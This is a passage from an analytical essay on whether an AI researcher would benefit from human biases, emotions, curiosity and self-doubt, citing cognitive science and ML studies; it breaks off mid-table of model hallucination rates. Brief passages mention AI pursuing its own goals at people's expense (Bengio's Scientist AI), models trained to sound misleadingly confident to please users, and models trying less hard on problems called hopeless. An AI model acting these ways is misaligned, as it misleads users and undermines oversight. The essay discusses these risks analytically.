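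On this account, a heuristic is only as good as its fit to a particular set of limits. Rounding π to 3 is wise for someone doing mental arithmetic, for example, but a computer has no reason to do it. Lieder and Griffiths note that sufficiently large changes in a mind's limits may mean redoing the analysis, and moving from a brain to a data centre is a very large change.

The reply works well for some biases. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people judge how likely something is by recalling a few instances and counting. If someone recalls three days, for example, and all were rainy, the raw count makes rain certain, which is too extreme. On their account, people therefore move the estimate towards the middle, much as the second researcher moved the reading towards zero. Adding one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day would give an estimate of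 80 per cent. Zhu and colleagues argue that this correction makes estimates more accurate but less consistent with one another, and can lead people to rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. If they are right, people need the correction because they draw so few mental samples, and a faster mind that could draw thousands would hardly need it.

Other shortcuts would still be needed even with much more computing power. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention chess, which has a perfect strategy that no computer can find because there are too many possible games. A machine can search further than a person before it resorts to a rule of thumb, but it still has to use one.

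The reply fails altogether when researchers lack data rather than time. In the worked example, neither researcher was short of time. If a mind thought about a single reading for a thousand years, the reading would still have a variance of 9, and the mind would still do better to halve the reading. Gigerenzer and Brighton stress this point and list as a misconception the belief that people use heuristics only because of their cognitive limitations.

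Language models provide a direct test, because their developers can hold the data fixed and increase the computing power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With the usual settings, making the models larger or repeating the text more often eventually made their predictions worse. They fixed this by greatly increasing weight decay, which pulls a model's internal numbers towards zero during training and is closely related to the halving rule. For the largest models, the best setting was more than 30 times the standard one. So with the data fixed, the models needed a stronger bias as computing power increased.

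Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that strong weight decay made predictions worse at every level of computing power they tried when all the text was new to the model. But when the model had to reread the same text, strong weight decay reduced their measure of overfitting by about 70 per cent. The best strength of weight decay rose as data became scarcer and as computing power increased. Their models had at most a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the leading systems, which have far more.

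Kim and colleagues also found that extra computing power can replace some of the bias. They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. An average of three modest models beat the best result they projected for a single model of any size, and in larger groups the best weight decay for each model was lower than for a model used alone. Averaging probably helps because it cancels some of the variance that weight decay would otherwise have to suppress. Combined with larger models, the method did as well as they would expect the standard approach to do with about five times as much text. The gain is limited because all the models learned from the same text, and averaging can't remove the effect of an accidental pattern in that text on all of them.

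Research differs from training a language model, but both involve drawing conclusions from limited evidence, and evidence is often most limited where a discovery would matter most. A doctor studying a newly identified disease may have only a dozen patients. A fast machine would have no more patients to study, though it could design better experiments where experiments are possible and use knowledge of related diseases. Using that knowledge means assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the new disease resembles the old ones.

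Even a large amount of data may be too little for a complex model to beat a simple rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study that gave 14 sophisticated investment models ten years of stock prices and compared them with dividing the money equally. Equal division ranked first of the 15 strategies on one measure of risk-adjusted returns and fifth on another, and none of the models consistently earned more. Markets are noisy and change, so old prices are a poor guide to new ones. Collecting more old prices would help only if the market had stayed much the same.

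A mind with more computing power should therefore drop the biases that save calculation and keep those that make up for missing data, weakening them as it gets more data. A machine might do this better than people do, because its designers can set the strength of a bias explicitly and test several settings on data they have held back. But those tests are least reliable when data are scarce, which is also when the choice of setting matters most.

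### Confirmation bias is a different matter

None of this justifies confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence that fits what one already believes. A third researcher with the same instrument might be convinced that the true value is above 2 and throw out every lower reading as an equipment fault. If the noise follows a bell curve, the remaining readings will average about 4.4. With one accepted reading, the expected squared error is 9, the same as for the unbiased researcher, so the bias doesn't help even when data are scarce. With 100 accepted readings, the error is 5.76, compared with 0.09 for the unbiased researcher. More readings would barely reduce it, because the researcher would filter them in the same way.

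The halving rule also leaves a permanent error if nobody adjusts it, but a colleague who knows the rule can double the result to recover the plain average. The third researcher's colleagues can't recover readings that nobody kept, and they may not know any are missing.

A firm prior belief can look like confirmation bias. A physicist who hears of a perpetual motion machine and suspects a hidden battery is relying on a vast amount of earlier evidence, and is right to ask for more than one demonstration. The physicist would be biased if they accepted an equally shaky experiment because they liked its result. Someone can have strong expectations and still hold evidence on both sides to the same standard.

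Lieder and Griffiths list confirmation bias among the errors that other researchers have partly explained as sensible behaviour, on the grounds that people's habits suit everyday life better than laboratory puzzles. That may excuse some of the ways people search for evidence, since it can be efficient to look first where a theory predicts something unusual, but it doesn't excuse discarding the evidence they find.

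Motivated reasoning is even harder to defend, because what someone wants to be true is usually unrelated to what is true. A researcher who hoped for a value near zero and shaded every reading towards it would have done as well as the one who halved them, but only by luck. If the same researcher had hoped for a value of 20, they would have shaded the readings the other way. The statistical case for bias therefore does not refute Sotala's argument that people hold some beliefs because they are popular or flattering. The bias and variance arithmetic gives no reason to want such motives in a machine.

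## Does choosing what to investigate require emotion?

Wanting a particular answer distorts research, but a researcher who wanted nothing would have trouble choosing a project. A biologist could spend tomorrow counting the bristles on a fly, sequencing its genes or finding out why the species is dying out. Each project would produce true statements, but a biologist who didn't care about any of the results couldn't rank the projects, however much data about flies she had. Several philosophers and neuroscientists have argued that emotion provides the ranking. On their view, a mind without emotion would be a poor investigator because nothing would stand out as worth pursuing.

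Requiring emotion could mean that an investigator has to feel something, or only that it needs some mechanism to rank its options and direct its attention. There are good reasons to think it needs such a mechanism, but very little evidence that it also has to feel anything.

### The Iowa gambling task

The best-known evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa. They studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. These patients kept most of their intelligence, but they had abnormal emotional reactions and made bad decisions in daily life. Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that people learn to associate an option with the bodily reactions that followed similar choices in the past. When they consider the option again, the reaction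 returns and works as an alarm or an incentive, so they don't have to reason through every possibility.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a card game in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). A player starts with $2,000 of play money and turns over cards from four decks. Every card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. On average, the player loses $25 a card from the $100 decks and gains $25 a card from the $50 decks. Players are not told these averages, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

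The bad decks look good at first. In one, nine cards in a row pay $100 with no loss, and then the next card pays $100 but loses $1,250. A player keeping a running average would value this deck at $100 a card after nine cards and minus $25 after ten.

Players without brain damage began choosing the better decks before they could explain which strategy worked best. They also began to sweat slightly before risky choices, which the experimenters detected by measuring the electrical conductance of their skin. The patients never developed this response and kept choosing badly, even after some of them had worked out which decks were bad. Bechara and his colleagues concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without them. If the same is true of research, a machine could know a great deal about a field and still choose its projects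 badly.

### What the players knew

The experimenters had measured the players' knowledge by stopping the game periodically and asking them to say all they knew about what was going on. People often leave things out when they answer such broad questions, especially things they are unsure about. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore asked 20 students the original questions and gave 20 others a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, named the one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimated its gains and losses.

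The original questions gave much the same results as before, but with the questionnaire, most players could already identify a good deck when the experimenters first stopped the game, after 20 cards. (A deck counted as good if it had done well for that player so far, because the $100 decks pay better early on.) Almost everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. The players' answers were better than their play, perhaps because some were still trying out the other decks. Maia and McClelland showed that the choices could be explained without assuming an unconscious hunch, though they didn't prove that conscious knowledge drove the choices.

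In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their hypothesis had never depended on unconscious knowledge. They claimed that emotional signals help people act on what they know. Their main evidence was that the patients could know which decks were bad and still choose them.

This is a fair reply, but the patients may instead find it hard to abandon a choice that used to win. The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins. The patients then played about as well as everyone else. If they had lacked a general sense of which options were good, they should have done badly in this version too. Bechara and colleagues argue that giving up a losing habit requires an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland (2005) point out that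 the damaged region connects directly to the striatum, a part of the brain that helps to select actions. The signal could take that route without producing any bodily reaction.

The evidence from sweating has also become weaker. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies of healthy players and found a correlation of only 0.22 between the anticipatory response and success in the game. In eight studies that compared the response to good and bad decks, the effect was 0.10. They suspect that both figures are too high, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Players may also be responding to large swings between winning and losing rather than to how bad a deck is. In the original game, the bad decks have the largest swings. When other researchers gave the good decks the larger swings, players sweated more before choosing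 those.

The remaining observation is that some people can describe a good choice and still not make it, at least when they have to drop an option that once rewarded them well. This matters for research because a method that produced three good papers may not produce any more. But the observation doesn't establish that a lack of emotion causes the failure.

### Better bets and slower lunches

Damage to the same region can also improve decisions. *Taking gambles at face value* describes an investment game in which investing was worth an average of $1.25 a round and passing was worth $1. Patients with this damage invested more often than healthy players and made more money, presumably because occasional losses didn't put them off.

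*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes a man called MJ, who had damage on both sides of the region. In a game, he chose one of two coloured squares and then bet on whether it would win. He won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy players, who averaged about £14. MJ didn't pick the winning square significantly more often than they did, but he bet more when his choice was likely to win, and the size of his previous bet influenced him less.

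Outside the laboratory, MJ could take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. The contrast suggests that he was good at valuing two options but bad at narrowing down many, and choosing a research project is more like the latter. But this is a single case, and MJ still had emotions. His motivation was normal, and he sometimes lost his temper for up to an hour over very little. None of these patients lacked emotion entirely, so their cases cannot show what a mind without emotion would do.

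Manohar and colleagues also described the players' choices with a standard learning rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The rule gives each option a number, which rises after a better result than expected and falls after a worse one. It correctly predicted 77 per cent of choices. The numbers serve much of the function that Damasio assigns to somatic markers, since they record how an option has turned out and make it more or less likely to be chosen next time. A programmer can write the rule in one line. Even Damasio's hypothesis doesn't strictly require a body, because it allows the brain to represent a bodily reaction without producing one.

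### Knowing what to ignore

Players of the card game can see all four of their options, but researchers rarely start with a complete list. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that a mind needs emotions before it chooses among options, when it settles what to consider.

De Sousa's argument starts from the frame problem, a puzzle that grew out of early work on artificial intelligence. Any intelligent agent knows far more than it can use at once and could draw endless conclusions from it, so it has to ignore nearly all of it. But to find out whether a fact is irrelevant, it seems the agent must first retrieve the fact and think about it, which takes the effort it was trying to save. "No logic determines salience", de Sousa wrote, in a line Majeed quotes in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* On his account, emotions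 solve this problem by making a few things stand out before reasoning begins. For example, someone frightened by a snake doesn't review everything they know about reptiles.

Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* gives an example of what happens when nothing stands out. A man who cleaned petrol tankers couldn't see how much water he had put into a dark tank, so he lit a cigarette lighter to look. He surely knew that petrol vapour burns, but he didn't think of it when he needed to. A twinge of fear would have helped him more than further knowledge.

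De Sousa thought that emotions direct attention by temporarily shutting out the rest of what a person knows, much as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Majeed accepts that shutting out knowledge makes a reaction faster, but denies that it is essential, because a fear that depends on background knowledge can still direct attention. Majeed thinks an emotion only needs to mark some things as good or bad, so that a person attends to them and neglects the rest.

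This correction helps the case for machines, because a system can mark things as good or bad without feeling anything. Seager doubted that AI could detect relevance, partly because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, made simple arithmetic errors. That evidence is now out of date. Language models have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians, which involves picking a few useful facts out of an enormous literature. Training makes some continuations of an argument more likely than others, so the models don't examine every fact in turn. De Sousa was right that exhaustive reasoning can't solve the problem, but emotion is not the only alternative.

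A defender of de Sousa could reply that these models learned what is relevant from human writing, and that people wrote about what they cared about. This is a good account of where the skill came from, but a model can use the skill without sharing the feelings that produced it, just as a student can learn from a frightened instructor which chemicals not to mix.

### Polanyi's intellectual passions

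Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the strongest claim about emotion in science itself. In *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research*, a passage from his book *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi (1958) gives scientists' excitement a logical function, rejecting the usual view that it is a by-product with no effect on their findings. He argues that only a tiny fraction of knowable facts are of scientific interest, and that scientists recognise them through a sense of intellectual beauty. He writes that inquiry would spread out into "a desert of trivialities" without such passions.

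Polanyi's example is Johannes Kepler, who announced his third law of planetary motion in a "sacred fury" of joy. The law relates the time a planet takes to go round the sun to the size of its orbit. In Polanyi's view, Kepler was both expressing his mood and claiming that the law mattered. Later astronomers agreed that it did.

But Kepler is an awkward example for Polanyi, because he was at least as enchanted by his earlier theory that the spacing of the planets' orbits follows from the five regular solids, nested inside one another. The theory was beautiful but false, and he never entirely gave it up. Polanyi allows that a passion can be right or wrong, so the example doesn't refute him, but it does mean that the feeling can't be trusted until something else has checked it. Polanyi also wants scientists to use a sense of beauty to decide when to uphold an idea against the evidence, and here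 passion could easily become the motivated reasoning that makes human research worse.

The harder part of Polanyi's argument is that nobody can define scientific beauty dispassionately, any more than they can define the beauty of a painting. If so, nobody could write a rule for a machine to follow. In 1958, that would have seemed to rule out a machine with scientific taste, but engineers can now train a system on thousands of examples that people have judged. The system can learn to predict the judgements even if nobody, including the judges, can state the rule. Such a system might only reproduce the fashions of its judges. Polanyi's argument doesn't settle whether it could do better, because a skill that nobody can put into words may still require no passion.

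### Simon's interrupts

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, noted in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that people can attend to only one or a few things at a time, and that they have many needs in a world full of unpredictable threats and opportunities. He argued that a system in this position needs two mechanisms. One ends work on a goal so that no single goal takes up all the system's attention, which bears on when a researcher should give up. The other interrupts current work when something urgent happens. Simon wrote that this interruption mechanism has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion.

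Suppose a telescope is working through a list of 500 stars when another star explodes. The explosion will soon fade, while the listed stars will still be there next year. An observatory that always finished its list first would miss the more valuable observation.

NASA's Swift satellite has had an interrupt of this kind since its launch in 2004. One of its instruments watches a large part of the sky for gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of high-energy radiation. When it detects one, software compares the burst with the planned target and, if the burst ranks higher, turns the satellite towards it within a minute or two. An astronomer might feel excited when making the same decision, but nobody supposes that the satellite does.

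Simon's argument therefore supports the need for a functional equivalent of emotion, but not for felt emotion. Much of the dispute over emotionless researchers comes from confusing the two. Critics are right that an investigator with no way to rank goals or respond to surprises would be hopeless. But if some mechanism ranks its goals and interrupts its work when something unexpected happens, the investigator might do without dread, excitement and envy, as enthusiasts claim.

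It is harder to argue that the feeling itself is indispensable. That would require naming a research task that a machine with good signals but no feelings would fail. The gambling experiments don't identify such a task, because they measure choices and sweating, and an unfelt signal could produce both. Feelings may still matter a great deal to whether a machine can suffer or whether its life is worth anything to it, but those questions don't affect how well it chooses experiments.

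The distinction also weakens the enthusiasts' claim. If a machine needs a mechanism that serves the function of emotion, that mechanism can be badly adjusted. An interrupt that fires too easily would keep the machine from finishing anything, and one that fires too rarely would leave it working through a list, like the observatory. A designer can change the setting, which is an advantage over a human, but first has to know the right one.

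The need might shrink without some of the limits Simon described. A system that could run a thousand copies of itself could give each goal its own copy, and no copy would have to drop its work when another goal became urgent. But if all the copies need the same microscope, they still have to decide which one uses it first.

### Curiosity as a calculation

Curiosity is the strongest candidate for an emotion that guides research. *Automating science* (2026), a blog post by a biophysics researcher, says it is still a large part of what motivates individual scientists, and suggests that evolution favoured it because knowledge gathered in easy times may be useful in an uncertain future. AI researchers have tried to quantify this function.

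One well-known method comes from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Deepak Pathak and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. A program moves around a video game and constantly predicts what it will see next. It then receives a reward for being wrong:

curiosity reward = (η / 2) × (distance between predicted and actual features)²

Here η is a constant that sets the strength of the reward, and the features are a compressed description of the scene. When the program first opens a door, it predicts the result badly and gets a large reward. After fifty openings, it predicts well and gets almost no reward, so it looks for something new. This behavior resembles boredom, though nobody programmed boredom into it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program using this method learned to get through about a third of the first level with no reward for progress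 in the game.

The rule's weakness is that some things are unpredictable but uninteresting. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on the first viewing and on the millionth. The program therefore keeps getting reward from the random screen long after the things it can learn have stopped producing any.

Pathak and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They trained the features to capture only what helps the program work out which action it has just taken, which excludes things like leaves blowing in the wind. This doesn't help if the program controls the noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the program a remote control that switched to a random channel. The program learned to solve the maze much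 more slowly, because changing channels kept producing images it couldn't predict.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a better rule in 1991, which rewards improvement in a program's predictions rather than their error. Under this rule, the random screen gives no reward once the program has learned that 0.5 is the best guess. But improvement is hard to measure in a complicated world. The rule could also reward a program for years for memorising telephone directories, because its predictions would steadily improve. And it could lead the program to abandon a deep problem after a long period without better predictions, even if the program was about to find the idea that would make sense of everything.

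Human curiosity has similar faults. People sit for hours at slot machines, and researchers have spent careers on patterns that turned out to be noise. So the failure of the simple rule doesn't prove that curiosity has to be felt. But none of these rules measures importance. A program can keep failing to predict telephone numbers, or learn them with perfect efficiency, and still be in Polanyi's desert of trivialities.

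### A scientist with no goals of its own

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes doing without the drive altogether. It describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities and not just a best guess. Bengio and his colleagues propose this for safety, because they fear that a very capable AI with its own goals might pursue them at people's expense. If the design works, it would also be a nearly pure example of the detached researcher.

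One objection is that a scientist must choose which experiments to run as well as answer questions, and a system that wants nothing has no reason to choose any of them.

Part of the objection can be answered, because finding the experiment that would best separate two theories is a problem in probability. Suppose a disease is equally likely to be infectious or inherited. If it is infectious, an antibiotic has a 90 per cent chance of helping a patient, and if it is inherited, only a 10 per cent chance. Whatever the result of the trial, one theory will then be 90 per cent likely. Measured in bits, the uncertainty falls from 1 to about 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits of information. Now suppose that a vitamin has a 50 per cent chance of helping under either theory. The result is just as hard to predict, but it doesn't change the probability of either theory, so the gain is zero. Watching the random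 television would also give a gain of zero. A machine could do this calculation for a million possible experiments without wanting to run any of them.

A Scientist AI can't choose the theories, though. Half a bit of information about the cause of a disease scores the same as half a bit about the number of grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom argues that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, and imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If that is right, a Scientist AI wouldn't develop an interest in medicine simply by becoming better at science. People would have to tell it which uncertainties they wanted to reduce and how much each mattered to them.

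Under this arrangement, the machine applies its competence to people's goals, which slows the research. A laboratory that tests ten thousand compounds a day can't wait for a person to approve each one, so its owners will be tempted to let the machine run whichever experiment it ranks highest. The system as a whole is then pursuing a goal, even if the part that makes predictions still has none. The part that generates theories must also choose, since it can't work out every possible theory, and its training will have taught it which ones to develop first. Although a researcher with no desires seems possible, it is much harder to imagine one with no priorities.

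Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, think that people should still choose the research questions. They assume that AI has become more accurate and less biased than human scientists, and grant for the sake of argument that it understands human values perfectly. They compare its choice of questions to a perfect election forecast, which couldn't replace voting because the result gets its authority from the citizens' own deliberation. This is a reason to let people decide which problems matter, whether or not they would decide better, but it doesn't count against AI's ability as a researcher.

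### Is choosing a problem different in kind from solving one?

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that problem selection is "categorically different" from problem solving. Choosing a good problem draws on judgements about theoretical significance, practical difficulty, the field's needs and the available resources, as well as on a human need to understand the universe. The paper argues that these are hard to specify formally. Machine learning needs a numerical target, so it favours questions that come with one.

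The paper's example is the search for a solid material to replace the flammable liquid in batteries. Existing software can generate candidate materials with almost any requested property, but people have to choose whether to request high conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture, based on what they think is holding the field back.

The paper cites Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million research papers as evidence that AI distorts this kind of choice. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied. The finding is worrying, but it doesn't support the case for emotion, because the scientists who chose those topics had ordinary human emotions and still moved towards problems with plenty of data.

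Choosing a problem may not differ in kind from solving one, because solving a hard problem involves choosing smaller ones throughout. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem has to guess which intermediate result would help and is within reach. That guess weighs significance against difficulty, as the choice of a research programme does. AI systems now make such guesses well enough to settle open problems, although people posed those problems. Nobody gave the systems a formal specification of a promising intermediate result.

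Small and large choices differ mainly in how long it takes to find out whether they were good. It may take minutes to see that an intermediate result is useless. It may take thirty years to see whether a research programme was worthwhile, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. This makes it hard to train a machine to choose programmes. It is also hard for people to learn, especially as a scientist makes perhaps five or ten such choices in a career. A machine could study the results of thousands of past programmes, but abandoned ones leave few published traces, so it would learn mainly from the successes.

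Part of choosing what to investigate is a question of values, which experiments can't settle. For example, how much conductivity people should give up for a battery that is easier to recycle depends on what they care about. An investigator has to get those values from somewhere, but it doesn't have to feel them. A statistician with no interest in kidneys can still pick the most useful kidney trial once patients and doctors have said which outcomes matter to them.

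## Does self-doubt catch errors?

Defenders of human researchers often credit self-doubt with catching errors, but the word covers three things that can occur separately. A doctoral student may feel inadequate and suspect that the university admitted her by mistake. She may have low confidence in a particular conclusion, giving one step of her proof a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Or she may habitually check every step of every proof, even when she feels sure of it.

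Only checking finds errors, but low confidence in one step of a proof makes checking more efficient because the researcher knows where to look first. A feeling of inadequacy doesn't help her find the faulty step, because it applies equally to every step. It might make her check more, but it might also stop her from showing the proof to a colleague who would have seen the gap. An artificial mind could probably do without the feeling, as long as it still doubted the conclusions that warranted doubt and checked them.

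### Overconfident and insecure at once

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence, using a ten-question quiz as an example. A student who expects to get five answers right but gets three shows overestimation. A student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her shows overplacement. The third kind, overprecision, is being too certain of one's answers. Psychologists test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the length of the Nile, for example. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

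The same person can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did while wrongly believing that others did better. On easy tasks they do the reverse. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students estimated their chances of beating a fellow student in a contest on the native plants of the Amazon. Their average estimate was only 6 per cent, though it should have been close to 50 because one of the two had to win.

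This can happen without vanity or insecurity. Suppose everyone in a class expects to score 5, but the quiz is so hard that they all score 1. Each student senses that it went badly but allows that this impression may be too gloomy, and guesses 2. Students know less about how the others did, so they stay closer to their original expectation and guess that the others scored 3. They all overestimate their own scores and think they did worse than the rest. Moore and Healy show that this pattern follows from Bayes's law, so a perfectly rational mind with the same information would make the same mistakes. An artificial researcher would avoid them only if it had better information about its own and others' performance.

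If the pattern from quizzes carries over to research, most of which is hard, scientists should tend to overrate their chances of being right while suspecting that their colleagues are better. That would explain how someone can feel like a fraud and still publish a false result with great confidence. On things that feel easy, such as following the rules, scientists should tend to think they are better than their colleagues, and *Bounded research ethicality* reports that researchers on average rate themselves above others at following good research practice.

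Overprecision, or being too sure that one's answer is right, is the kind of overconfidence that matters most for catching errors, since people who are too sure of a result have little reason to check it. It is also the most persistent kind. Moore and Healy report that asking the question differently can reduce it but doesn't make people too unsure of their answers.

Experts can be overconfident too. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a study that compared doctors' diagnoses of patients who died in intensive care with their autopsies. Doctors who had been "completely certain" were wrong 40 per cent of the time. Patients who die are probably more likely to have been misdiagnosed than patients who recover, so the figure may be too high for doctors' work in general. Scientific training doesn't seem to improve judgement much either. In *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, Dingledine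 (2018) gave scientists at all career stages some of the problems that Kahneman and his colleagues had given to undergraduates decades earlier, and got essentially the same results.

### The cost of too much and too little doubt

The Brier score, which meteorologists developed to grade weather forecasts, measures misplaced confidence. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better.

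Take a researcher who is right 70 per cent of the time. If she always claims to be 100 per cent sure, she has a penalty of 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.30. If she always says 70 per cent, the penalty is 0.09 when she is right and 0.49 when she is wrong, which averages 0.21. If she always says 50 per cent, it is 0.25 every time. In general, for someone who is right with probability q and always states confidence p:

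Expected penalty = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part depends on how much she knows, and the second on how far her confidence is from her success rate. Being overconfident adds as much to the second part as being underconfident by the same amount. If she said 40 per cent, her average penalty would be 0.30, the same as when she claimed to be certain. The doctors who were certain but right 60 per cent of the time would score 0.40, compared with 0.24 if they had said 60 per cent.

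Saying 70 per cent doesn't correct any mistakes, though. The researcher is well calibrated but still wrong three times in ten. She does better if she can tell her strong conclusions from her weak ones. Suppose half of her conclusions are 90 per cent likely to be right, the other half are 50 per cent likely, and she knows which are which. She is still right 70 per cent of the time, but her average penalty falls to 0.17.

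She can also use this knowledge to check her work. Of 100 conclusions, she can expect 30 to be wrong, with 25 of those among the 50 she doubts. If she only has time to check 50, she can check the ones she doubts and find 25 errors, provided her checks are reliable. Someone who doubted everything equally would have to choose 50 at random and would find about 15. A machine with enough time to check all 100 would find every error without doubting any one conclusion more than another, so this kind of doubt is useful partly because time is limited. But many checks in research require a new experiment, and a tireless machine would still have to choose which ones to run.

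### Are some illusions useful?

Unwarranted confidence doesn't improve accuracy, but it may keep people working. Kahneman writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that he has never met a successful scientist who can't exaggerate the importance of their work. He believes that anyone without "a delusional sense of significance" will wilt under the many small failures and rare successes that most researchers experience.

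This is an impression rather than a finding, and it concerns only successful scientists. Unsuccessful ones may exaggerate just as much. Overestimating a question's importance is also different from being too sure of the answer. A biologist who overestimates how much her beetle can explain about evolution could still measure it carefully.

Roush (2013), in *Nine Lessons for Innovators from a Nobel Prize-Winning Psychologist*, makes a similar argument about technology companies. Only about 35 per cent of small businesses in the United States survive for five years, and Roush argues that few founders would start a company if they fully took in these odds. His example is the eight engineers who left good jobs in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, whose former employees later created Intel and AMD.

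People don't have to be deluded to start a project that will probably fail, however. If a project would take a year, has a one in ten chance of success, and would be worth fifty years of work if it succeeded, someone with perfectly accurate beliefs could decide to start it. But anyone who does has a nine in ten chance of wasting a year, and most people might reasonably prefer something safer. Overestimating their chances helps people take a gamble that is good on average but frightening. A machine with no career to lose might take the same gamble knowing the true odds.

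The illusory optimism that gets people started also makes it harder for them to stop. Kahneman describes studies by Thomas Åstebro of a Canadian programme that assessed inventions and predicted failures with remarkable accuracy. Of the inventors told their project was hopeless, 47 per cent carried on anyway, and on average they doubled their losses before giving up. Those who scored high on a measure of optimism were more likely to carry on.

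The paper *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* separates the situations in which optimism can help from those in which it can't. Confidence doesn't affect a roll of the dice. But in an exam or a job interview, pessimists prepare less and give up sooner, so their expectations partly fulfil themselves. Research involves both kinds of situation. A chemist's optimism can't change whether a drug blocks an enzyme, but it may help her find one that does by keeping her looking for longer.

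Suppose the chemist has a 30 per cent chance of success if she works at full effort. If she believed that figure, she would work less hard and have a 15 per cent chance. If she believed her chance was 60 per cent, she would work at full effort and have a 30 per cent chance. The false belief doubles her chance, but only because her effort depends on what she expects. A machine that worked at full effort whatever it expected would have the same 30 per cent chance with an accurate belief, and would be better able to notice when the odds got worse.

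So a mind that doesn't need encouragement doesn't seem to need this illusion. People may not need it either, if they can get encouragement elsewhere. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (Bortolotti, 2018) suggests that optimistic beliefs help people reach their goals when they support a sense of being competent and effective. That sense could come from real successes as well as imagined ones. A machine might also need encouragement. Language models are trained on many texts that describe certain problems as hopeless, and they might try less hard on those problems than on ones the texts show people solving.

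Sotala noted that unwarranted confidence also attracts allies, and Kahneman writes that organisations reward people who offer misleading certainty more than those who tell the truth. Clinicians who appear unsure can seem weak. An artificial researcher with no ego would still learn to sound confident if its users preferred confident answers and its developers trained it to please them.

Groups can make doubt safer to express. Kahneman recommends the psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem". When a group is about to commit to a plan, its members imagine that a year has passed and the plan has been a disaster, and each spends five to ten minutes writing a history of what went wrong. Even the plan's supporters then have to look for its faults, and nobody seems disloyal for finding one. People can check a plan this way without feeling inadequate, so there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't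 do the same.

### How often language models guess

Language models can be overconfident even though they have no pride to protect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, argues that most earlier tests encouraged guessing because they gave credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones. The new test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer.

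The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. It leaves out every question that the model got right, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that never declined to answer would have a rate close to 100 per cent, however much it knew.

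In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model. None of these leading models has feelings of inadequacy in any obvious sense, yet some are much more likely than others to say they don't know.

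The table uses the firm's figures to estimate how the models handled every 100 questions. It also includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score. The last column shows the result if each wrong answer lost four points instead of one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if errors cost four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
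| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 50% | 48 | −5 |
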